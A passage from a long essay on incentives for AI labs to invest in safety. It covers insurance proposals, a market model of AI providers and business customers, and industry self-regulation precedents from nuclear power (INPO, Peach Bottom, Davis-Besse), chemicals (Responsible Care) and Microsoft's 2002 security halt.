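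The comparison is misleading, though, because much of the money may not go to safety work. A grant to study how to detect deceptive models would count as safety spending, but a grant for malaria nets wouldn't. Anthropic's filing also includes a $200 million commitment to study AI's economic effects with governments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). This research may help societies prepare for job losses, but it doesn't make Claude safer.

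The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, made a similarly mixed promise in October 2025. It committed $25 billion to health and curing diseases, and to technical solutions for "AI resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. Only the second area could include safety spending, and the foundation didn't announce how it would divide the money or how much it would spend each year. If it spent a tenth of the money on resilience over ten years, that would average $250 million a year.

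Gifts of shares have other limitations. They don't give a lab's own safety team more chips, and a fund that holds the lab's shares can give away more when the lab is worth more.

### What insurers would need

Liability insurance can make a company less careful because the company has less to lose from an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. It can also make the company more careful, because the insurer stands to lose money and may insist on precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the second effect is larger. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

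Insurance can only improve a company's incentives if they are too weak. One reason they might be is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a lab with $50 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage to other people, and a new precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save society an expected $1 billion a year, but its value to the lab depends on how the lab is insured.

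| Insurance | What the precaution saves the lab each year |
|---|---|
| None | $250 million |
| Full cover, with a premium equal to the expected damage | $1 billion |
| Full cover, at the same premium for every lab | Nothing |

If the precaution costs $600 million a year, the lab buys it only when its insurance premium depends on the lab's own risk. Flat-rate insurance makes the lab less careful than having no insurance, so the insurer must be able to tell a careful lab from a careless one.

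Trout lists several ways for an insurer to reduce losses. It can make the insured company pay part of each claim, monitor the company's behaviour, refuse cover to companies that lack certain safeguards, and investigate accidents before paying. It can also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules. But insurers sometimes underprice risks to win business, or encourage clients to treat safety requirements as a formality and hide information.

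He finds that frontier AI labs' incentives for safety are weak in several ways that insurers could correct. Labs race for market share, and each pays the full cost of its safety research while rivals share the benefits. Many are young companies whose founders may be overconfident. An AI accident comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would also damage every lab's reputation, so the lab that caused it would bear only part of the harm.

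Insurers mostly lack the conditions they would need to correct these problems. Ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, where Trout expects insurance to help most. He doesn't think a suitable market will appear by itself, so he proposes a law requiring the major developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer. Ideally, this would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. A single insurer wouldn't have to underprice to win customers, and would keep more of the benefit from any safety research it funded. The law would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover, because a lab insured by its own subsidiary still bears its own losses.

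Trout thinks a broad requirement for cheap, shallow cover would be worse. Labs could satisfy it with policies for routine mistakes and leave the catastrophic risk uninsured.

Setting the premium is the hardest part. Car insurers can use data from millions of crashes, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to price from. Trout takes examples of insurers pricing rare disasters from nuclear power, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. Even with those examples, an AI insurer would have to rely on tests and inspections inside the lab, and labs have been reluctant to give outsiders that much access. An insurer could at least make access a condition of cover, which a volunteer evaluator can't do.

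Some insurers have been moving to exclude AI risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of liability cover. Other companies are introducing cover for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Trout's employer combines insurance with safety standards and audits for AI agents. These products mostly serve businesses that use AI. They may encourage those businesses to choose reliable models, but they are very different from the catastrophe cover Trout wants the labs to buy.

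### What business customers pay for

Anthropic's largest customers have more immediate power over it than its shareholders do. Five of them provided about a quarter of its $33.24 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each, and the company says many customers can cut or stop their spending at any time. The invented lab from the first section spends $1.2 billion a year on all its safety work. It would be foolish to refuse a $50 million programme of safety tests if a customer that large insisted on one.

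But customers also leave for reasons unrelated to safety. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to unpopular models, concerns about how long it kept customers' data, and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. A lab that loses sales this way has a reason to move researchers to work on product quality. A powerful customer can also punish a lab for having limits, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.

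*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Bad advice would damage the agencies' reputations, so they want a safer model and will pay for it. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses add their own safety training before competing for customers.

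In the model, a business's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + (*n* + 1)^ρ)^β.

Here *n* is the number of training examples the provider collects for safety, and *k* is the number a business adds itself. The constant *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets the size of the extra cost from safety accidents, and β determines how quickly training reduces that extra cost. The exponent ρ makes the provider's general examples less useful to a particular business than the business's own.

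Suppose ρ and β are both 0.5 and the provider collects 9,999 examples, which are as useful to a travel agency as 100 of its own. If the agency adds 300, it has the equivalent of 400, and its accident costs fall by half. The provider would need another 150,000 examples to halve those costs by itself, but they would help every customer. If all examples cost the same, it is therefore cheaper overall for the provider to do the safety training once it has more than 500 such customers.

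The provider may still not do the work, because it can't collect the full value of its investment through its fees. If extra training costs it $60 million and saves its customers $100 million, but it can raise its fees by only $50 million, it loses $10 million even though the training saves more than it costs. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little for this reason, whether the standard is the industry's total profit or a broader measure that includes consumers.

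By contrast, competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety training than would maximise their combined profits, though their customers may welcome it. A travel agency with a better chatbot takes bookings from its rivals, so it gains more from the training than the industry as a whole does.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment whether it applies to the provider or to the businesses. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one business, found that weak rules could lower safety. Tsoy doesn't find this effect once the model includes competition and bargaining. Very strict standards, however, reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Making the provider liable for accidents leads to results similar to those of the original model, so a standard looks like the more direct remedy for the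 provider's underinvestment.

Tsoy's model covers only smaller errors, not catastrophes. A travel agency will notice if its chatbot invents a refund policy, and can ask its supplier to fix the problem. It has much less reason to pay for protection against someone stealing the underlying AI model to attack a power grid, since most of that damage would fall on people who aren't its customers.

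## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power companies already have an insurer somewhat like the one Trout proposes for AI labs. Its policyholders own it, and it charges safer plants less. It judges safety partly by the ratings of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a body the industry founded after the accident at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island plant in March 1979. The main history of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over 100 interviews.

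### Why one accident threatened every utility

In the 1970s, utilities ran nuclear plants much as they ran coal plants. *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a study by Stoneturn Consultants for a federal commission on nuclear policy, summarises Rees's finding that a "fossil fuel mentality" prevailed among managers, who had little sense of how much supervision a reactor needs. Officials told Rees that each utility had behaved like an island or an independent barony.

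Before the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities told each other too little of what they learned about operating safety. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so no serious damage followed. Nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake 18 months later, and part of their reactor's core melted. No industry-wide figure for what utilities spent on operating safety at the time appears to be public.

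The accident injured nobody, according to James Ellis, INPO's chief executive in 2010, but it hurt the rest of the industry financially. The country had 70 working reactors at the time, and companies later cancelled nearly 100 that they had planned or begun to build. The accident wasn't the only cause, because slower growth in electricity demand had already put many of those projects in doubt. Federal law also required the owners of other reactors to contribute if an accident did more damage to the public than the plant's own insurance could cover. A utility that ran its own plant well could therefore lose a lot of money because of an accident at another company's plant, which it had no right to inspect.

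The utilities had incorporated the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by October 1979, seven months after the accident. That month, a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, because obeying regulations would not guarantee safety. Rees points out that the utilities also wanted to escape stricter rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls the arrangement unusual, because the utilities oversee INPO but have given it authority to press any one of them to change.

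### Inspections and grades

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in January 2011, while considering whether oil companies needed something similar. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were INPO's permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. Most of the inspectors worked for companies that ran reactors and could take good ideas back to their employers, unlike embedded evaluators at AI labs, who come from outside the industry.

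The INPO team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing its findings. It watched operators in simulator exercises and examined maintenance, training and how the plant corrected its mistakes. The plant then had to say what it would do about each problem the team found. INPO has since added continuous monitoring between visits. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), a utility can compare its reactors with each other and with those across the industry.

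INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. About 10 to 15 percent of sites, or seven to ten, received a 3 or 4.

This meeting gave executives both of the expectations in Bicchieri's definition of a norm, because each executive learned how well the others' plants were doing and heard what the others thought of a poor performer. It also changed what executives paid attention to. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he was always clear about what was happening at his company's two Cook reactors, but less clear about two of its coal units.

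INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor. Utilities spent much more to meet its standards, because they had to do the work. Stoneturn Consultants report that 7 to 8 percent of staff at nuclear facilities had safety assurance jobs. If that share applied to all of the roughly 119,000 people working in power plants, between 8,300 and 9,500 of them had such jobs.

### The insurer and the regulator

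INPO cannot fine a plant or order it to close, so it needs help when embarrassment doesn't change a utility's behavior. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), provides some of that help. NEIL covers damage at the plant and the cost of replacing its electricity, and it charges top-rated sites lower premiums. It also requires owners to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. No utility had left INPO by 2011, and the oil-spill commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss cancelling coverage for any that did.

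NEIL can see INPO's ratings, so it can tell which plants are run carefully. Trout thinks an AI insurer would find this kind of assessment hardest. But NEIL insures owners against their own losses, so its premiums don't reflect the harm an accident would do to the public. Trout's AI insurer would have to price that harm too.

The NRC can issue fines and close plants. INPO meets with it four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that the NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's reports but could not take copies. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC had done so to some extent in 1982, when it cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and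 six because INPO was doing similar work.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, INPO told the company's top executives that the plant's performance was declining. A year later, it gave the plant a 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, and INPO's inspectors returned sooner than usual. By late 1986, the grade had improved only to a 4. The oil-spill commission wrote in 2011 that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept operating after it received one.

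The NRC learned on March 24, 1987 that operators were sleeping in the control room, and ordered the plant to shut down a week later. The oil-spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order. Pate's own account, in a letter that Philadelphia Electric's president, Austin (1988), forwarded to the NRC, points to a different cause. The company had hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to managers without success, then went to the NRC.

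INPO had been warning the company for 27 months by then. The NRC had also criticised the plant's management in 1986, with no more success. The plant finally shut down because insiders tipped off an agency with the power to close it.

INPO had more influence over what happened next. Philadelphia Electric's executives blamed the plant's operators and denied that the problem extended to head office. Pate told a committee of the company's board that improvements under this approach were unlikely to last, and a panel of industry executives agreed. INPO rated the plant 5 again that autumn. When INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation, the chief operating officer resisted before agreeing. Interviews from the investigation described rubber-band fights, video games, and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

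In January 1988, Pate wrote to the board committee that the operators' behaviour was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and that head office was responsible. He also asked Philadelphia Electric to give copies of his letter to its insurer NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, so the company now had to answer to all three about the same findings. Austin sent the letter to the NRC on January 29, saying it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), and other senior executives also lost their jobs.

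The NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, the largest in its history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989. Losing the plant's electricity for two years must have cost the owners far more than the fine.

I think Peach Bottom shows that INPO's power was more limited than the usual account suggests. INPO diagnosed the problem early, but it helped to remove the people responsible only after the regulator had closed the plant and the company needed permission to reopen it.

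### How much INPO improved safety

Ellis gave the oil-spill commission these figures for a typical American plant.

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | More than 91% |
| Automatic shutdowns per year | 7 | 0 |
| Workers' combined radiation exposure | 6 times the later level | About a sixth of the earlier level |

The improvement is large, but the figures can't show how much of it INPO caused. They start in the early 1980s, when INPO was already inspecting plants. Every American nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and no published study seems to have isolated INPO's effect.

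The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that government rules and enforcement also increased after the accident. Operators gained experience too, and owners had a strong financial reason to keep reactors running. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that raises its output from 63 to 91 percent of the maximum produces about 2.5 million more megawatt-hours a year, worth about $74 million at $30 per megawatt-hour, so an owner might well have fixed unreliable equipment without any pressure from other utilities.

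INPO also found in the mid-1980s that American plants were doing worse than those in Germany, France, Japan and Switzerland. Those countries had no INPO, so a country could run reactors well without one. INPO probably sped up the American improvement by spreading good methods and shaming the worst performers, but nobody can say by how much.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

On March 5, 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that corrosion had made a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's lid, according to NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. No accident followed, but the vessel is one of three barriers between the fuel and the environment. GAO called the corrosion the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

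The corrosion had continued for several years. INPO inspected plants about every two years, so its teams very probably visited while the hole was growing, but no visit got the problem fixed.

The NRC also missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The agency had let the plant postpone a shutdown for an inspection for cracked tubes, and leaks from those tubes caused the corrosion. According to *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum, 2016), the NRC announced in April 2002 that the plant was among the country's top performers, on the same day that it reported how serious the damage was. A regulator backing up INPO can force a utility to fix a known problem, but neither body recognised the danger at Davis-Besse in time. The NRC later fined the operator more than $5 million, and INPO expanded its work on safety culture.

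### The argument over secrecy

INPO's report on Davis-Besse was confidential, and outsiders saw it only because someone leaked it in November 2002 (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). INPO originally sent its plant evaluations to the whole industry. It later sent each one only to the utility concerned, but still told the chief executives the grades.

INPO's officials told GAO that publishing the evaluations would make utilities defensive and their staff less candid with evaluators. They said plants would then aim to meet the rules rather than exceed them.

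Even some industry leaders wanted more openness. In 1985, a group led by Lee Sillin, a former utility chairman, recommended naming the best plants and those that needed special attention. The industry accepted all of the group's recommendations except this one. The National Research Council proposed in 1992 that chronic poor performers be named and face losing their insurance. The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

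INPO's secrecy also reduced what the government published. GAO found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC didn't issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. Rees could study INPO's documents only because the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had to release its copies.

Inspectors need staff to be candid, which is a good reason to keep what staff tell them confidential but a weaker reason to keep a plant's grade secret. At Peach Bottom, INPO made progress with the company's leadership after taking its findings to people outside the company. Public grades would put similar pressure on other utilities, although they might make INPO reluctant to give low grades.

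### What made cooperation easier

The utilities' shared reputation gave them a reason to police each other, and the structure of their industry meant they lost little by doing so. Most had local monopolies, so a utility that lent its best engineers to a struggling neighbour didn't lose customers to it. State regulators also generally let utilities recover reasonable costs through customers' bills. INPO's 2010 budget was about 0.012 cents per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. In the two-lab game, these conditions reduce both the gain from undercutting a careful rival and the loss from being careful alone, so a modest penalty is enough to make high safety spending the better choice whatever the other lab does.

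The oil-spill commission doubted that oil companies could copy INPO without changes. They compete with each other, use more varied technology, and worry about exposing trade secrets or breaking antitrust law. But an oil-industry safety institute would have an advantage, because the government owns the offshore oil and could require companies to join before they drill.

INPO survived when some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, so local monopolies may have mattered more for founding it than for keeping it going. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join. They have to compete for investors and customers, and INPO built its system around established utilities. But an accident at a start-up's reactor could turn the public against other companies' reactors too.

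## Chemical makers after Bhopal

American chemical companies also set up a safety programme, Responsible Care, after a disaster at one firm, but their trade association had far less power over its members than INPO had over utilities. The programme ran for more than a decade without independent audits. Its effects are easier to study than INPO's because most chemical companies never joined and American plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government.

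### One company's disaster

On December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injured many thousands more. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) calls it the deadliest industrial accident on record. Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, also had a leak soon afterwards.

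After Bhopal, insurers quickly became reluctant to cover other chemical businesses, including some that posed no danger to the public. Dave Buzelli, then a vice president at Dow Chemical, recalled realising that a company with the best safety record in the world would still suffer if another company had an accident.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, while the unfavourable share rose from 40 to 58 percent. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a careful company couldn't repair its reputation by itself.

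### What members promised

Canadian chemical makers introduced Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it. Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000) reports that the British trade association adopted the guidelines in 1989 and later made them compulsory for members. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the programme in 1988. Its members ratified it in October 1989, and from then on companies had to take part to remain in the association.

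Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. They required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but didn't specify their size. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

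Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did in the programme's first decade. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because competition law often limits how far an industry group can punish its own members. In 1994, Gunningham identified collective-action problems in the programme in *Policing Pollution* and argued for a different way of regulating the industry.

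In 1992, the Public Interest Research Group tested compliance by sending 192 members' plants nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 percent responded, and that only 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced peer reviews in 1996, but the reviewers didn't check whether a company was obeying the law. When the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

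### Why dirtier companies joined

A company with high emissions had more to gain from joining. It was more likely to face lawsuits, protests and inspections, and membership let it argue that it followed accepted practice. It could also learn more from cleaner companies. With no outside checks, it could get some of these benefits without changing much.

King and Lenox tested this with data on about 1,500 companies, 130 of which belonged to the programme in 1990. They added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with the amount expected from a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry. Members tended to emit more than this benchmark and to operate in dirtier branches. They were also larger, more focused on chemicals and better known, judging by how many business students recognised their names.

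These differences make the programme's effect hard to measure. Suppose members cut pollution by 3 percent a year and non-members by 5 percent. The programme helped if members would have managed only 1 percent on their own, but made things worse if they would have managed 5 percent. Researchers therefore have to estimate what the same companies would have done without joining.

### Toxic emissions

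King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. After allowing for differences in size, visibility, business mix and initial emissions, they found that members improved more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996. The gap was about 0.045 standard deviations a year, which would add up to roughly a quarter of a standard deviation over six years.

Those adjustments can't remove unmeasured differences between companies, so King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, which cancels out anything about the company that stays constant. The gap was then no longer statistically significant. However, this test relied only on companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew by just 30.

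In another of their comparisons, the average yearly reduction in toxic emissions rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points for companies outside Responsible Care, but by only about 2 for members. The difference remained significant when they compared each company with itself. They suggest that Responsible Care may have directed public attention towards non-members, but they didn't test this explanation.

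*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used a larger sample of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and handled the selection problem differently. It looked for influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme even though nothing had changed in Louisiana. The method works only if cleaning up the first plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up the second. For companies with a single plant, the study used other influences, including whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

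Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4 percent a year, so this increase would cancel more than three and a half years of that decline. One possible reason is that companies relaxed once membership had protected them from outside pressure.

The size of that increase is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study with 2,735 plants, reported a main estimate that was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a 2 percent reduction in pollution per employee to a 12 percent increase. Both versions make a large reduction unlikely, but the evidence that membership increased pollution is weaker.

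### Accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a much more favourable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), which studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They used regulatory pressure over pollution to predict which companies would join, assuming this pressure had no direct effect on accidents. With this method, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. When they instead compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. They valued this smaller reduction at $180 million a year.

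The smaller estimate seems more reliable. A company under pressure over its pollution might tighten its safety procedures at the same time, which would inflate the larger estimates of the programme's effect. Those estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other. They imply that, for every 100 plants, membership prevented 5.75 accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes, nearly twice the reduction in accidents of all kinds. But matching can't account for unmeasured differences between companies.

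Li and colleagues used a similar statistical model and found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. Either the benefit was limited to the early years and the first companies to join, or the rest of the industry caught up.

Responsible Care may have done more to reduce accidents than pollution because companies had more reason to prevent accidents. An explosion destroys the owner's equipment and injures its workers, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on people nearby. Guidance on avoiding explosions is useful to managers even if nobody enforces it.

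### Share prices

Barnett and King asked whether one company's accident still hurt the others after Responsible Care began. They collected 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For 735 listed companies with chemical operations, they predicted each share's price from its past relationship with the stock market, then measured how far the actual price departed from the prediction over the five days after an accident at another company.

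| Period | Typical loss for other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| 1980 to Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Bhopal to 1989 | About 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000 | Negligible |

For a company worth $5 billion, a 1.1 percent loss is $55 million. The companies that had the accidents lost about the same percentage, on average, over the whole period.

Something other than Responsible Care could explain a difference between the periods before and after it began, so Barnett and King checked whether investors were just forgetting Bhopal as time passed. They found no sign of it. They also compared accidents at members of the trade association with accidents at non-members. Before the programme, other companies' share prices fell about 0.8 percentage points more after a member's accident than after a non-member's. That extra loss disappeared once the programme began.

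Companies that chose to join may have differed from those that didn't, so the researchers compared each company with itself over time. They also estimated how likely each company was to join, based on its size, its concentration in chemicals and the emissions of its branches. Their conclusions held after they corrected for this likelihood.

Non-members benefited as much as members when a member's accident stopped frightening investors, so a company could have stayed out and let the others pay. Lenox's *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006) nevertheless finds evidence that companies took part to maintain something that helped the whole industry. A possible reason, according to King and Lenox, is that a company as large as DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that joining can be worthwhile even if others free-ride,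 which means its threshold is zero in the threshold model.

Barnett and King think the programme calmed investors mainly through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions of dollars on advertising, and companies helped each other respond to emergencies. One city manager said visiting a local Exxon plant eased his fears because he had not known how much testing and monitoring went on there. Barnett and King didn't measure this communication directly, so their explanation is less certain than the change in share prices.

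### The industry's case

Defenders of Responsible Care argued that it had improved over time. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council responded to King and Lenox's research by saying that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added compulsory security measures that outsiders would verify. He also cited praise for the programme at that year's World Summit on Sustainable Development. Basta, writing in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, conceded that the programme might have started as a way to head off regulation, but thought its mandatory compliance and auditing put chemical makers ahead of other manufacturers.

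Praise at a summit shows only that the programme had a good reputation, which nobody disputed. The industry's falling emissions are better evidence. King and Lenox found that toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in about a decade. But non-members sped up their reductions more than members did, and Lenox attributed the general improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The industry's best evidence is the fall in accidents, at least for the early years.

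Government rules also expanded to cover more of the codes. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. The codes may have shown legislators what was practical, but by 2002 most of what members had promised was compulsory for non-members too.

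Responsible Care spread quickly and helped restore investors' confidence in the industry, but there is no good evidence that it reduced pollution. The AI labs' shared commitments, which also let each company decide how much to do, could have a similar result.

### Independent certification

The association announced in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify every member's management system. Certification became mandatory from 2005. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* quotes King as saying that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme.

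Vidovic and colleagues tested the change's effect on air emissions using data from 1995 to 2010. They measured how much emissions at members' plants shifted after 2005, then subtracted the shift at other chemical plants over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that altered emissions equally in both groups, such as a new technology. Their preliminary draft of December 2013 found that emissions fell slightly more at members' plants, but the difference was not statistically significant. Members' plants still polluted more than the others.

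Li and colleagues made the same comparison for accidents at 1,460 plants and also found no significant effect. They got the same result with two further methods that allow for companies choosing whether to join. They think certification might help more with pollution, where the original programme had failed, and cite 2013 work by Vidovic's team as showing that members cut emissions more after certification. The December draft doesn't support that claim with any confidence.

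Some better evidence comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that the chemical industry used as a model. The two studies of it that Vidovic and colleagues consider most systematic both found that certified plants reduced emissions more than uncertified ones. Certification could therefore make a voluntary programme more effective, though nobody has clearly shown that it did so for Responsible Care. The auditors check that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and can show progress towards them, but the company decides how ambitious those goals are.

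## Microsoft's security halt of 2002

Nuclear utilities and chemical makers acted together after one company's disaster hurt them all, whereas in software, Microsoft moved first. In February 2002, it stopped most work on Windows for about two months so its engineers could look for security flaws. It later required security checks in developing most of its products, and parts of the industry adopted similar methods. In 2024, a US government board concluded that Microsoft had stopped putting security first.

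### Why insecure software sold

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, explained software makers' incentives in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). An operating system becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because developers write more programs for it. The company that gets ahead early is hard to displace, so companies have an incentive to ship quickly and fix flaws in later versions. Security checks also make work harder for the outside developers whose programs attract users, so a company still competing for the market has another reason to leave the checks out.

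Buyers had trouble rewarding a more careful company because fewer flaws, unlike new features, didn't show up in a demonstration. Software licences generally disclaimed liability for damage, and an infected computer often did much of its harm to other people's machines. Security was therefore a safety tax that earned companies little.

Microsoft's products reflected these incentives. According to Microsoft (2003), the company typically switched a feature on if there was any chance a customer might want it. Each feature gave attackers another possible way in, including on computers whose owners never used it.

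Swoyer (2002), in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, quotes Dan Kusnetzky, an analyst at the research firm IDC, as saying that Microsoft had patched individual flaws instead of rethinking its designs, even though users had been complaining loudly for some time. But Windows ran on more than 90 percent of desktop computers, and most of its users had no convenient alternative.

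### The pressure of 2001

That was less true of web servers, the programs that deliver websites, because companies could switch to free alternatives such as Apache. In the summer of 2001, a worm (a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another) called Code Red spread through flaws in Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Services (IIS). Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software* repeats a figure of more than 300,000 infected computers in two weeks, some of them at the US Defense Department. Another worm, Nimda, followed on September 18 and spread by email, shared folders and infected websites, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001).

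Within days, John Pescatore of the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look immediately for alternatives to IIS. He argued that installing its "almost weekly" fixes made it more expensive to own, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001). He wanted companies to avoid IIS until Microsoft had rewritten it from scratch and the public had tested the new version. Microsoft replied that IIS was as secure as its competitors' products, and IT World Canada found users who agreed and blamed companies that hadn't installed the fixes.

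Microsoft's rivals saw an opportunity, and in November 2001 Oracle began advertising its database software as "unbreakable", although researchers soon published ways to break into it. Researchers also found a serious flaw in Microsoft's new Windows XP within months of its release that autumn (Route Fifty, *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade*, 2014).

Microsoft spent part of the autumn of 2001 reviewing its security programmes and calling its most important customers. On January 15, 2002, its chairman, Bill Gates, sent every employee a memo titled "Trustworthy computing". He told them to choose security whenever they had to decide between fixing a security problem and adding a feature. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the whole memo, in which Gates warned that new features "won't matter unless customers trust our software". He was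 also trying to sell .NET, a set of products that would handle customers' data over the internet, so distrust threatened future sales as well as existing ones.

Gates's memo launched Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, according to *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002). Cherry thought it was more likely to succeed than the other two because it came from the top of the company.

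### Two months without new features

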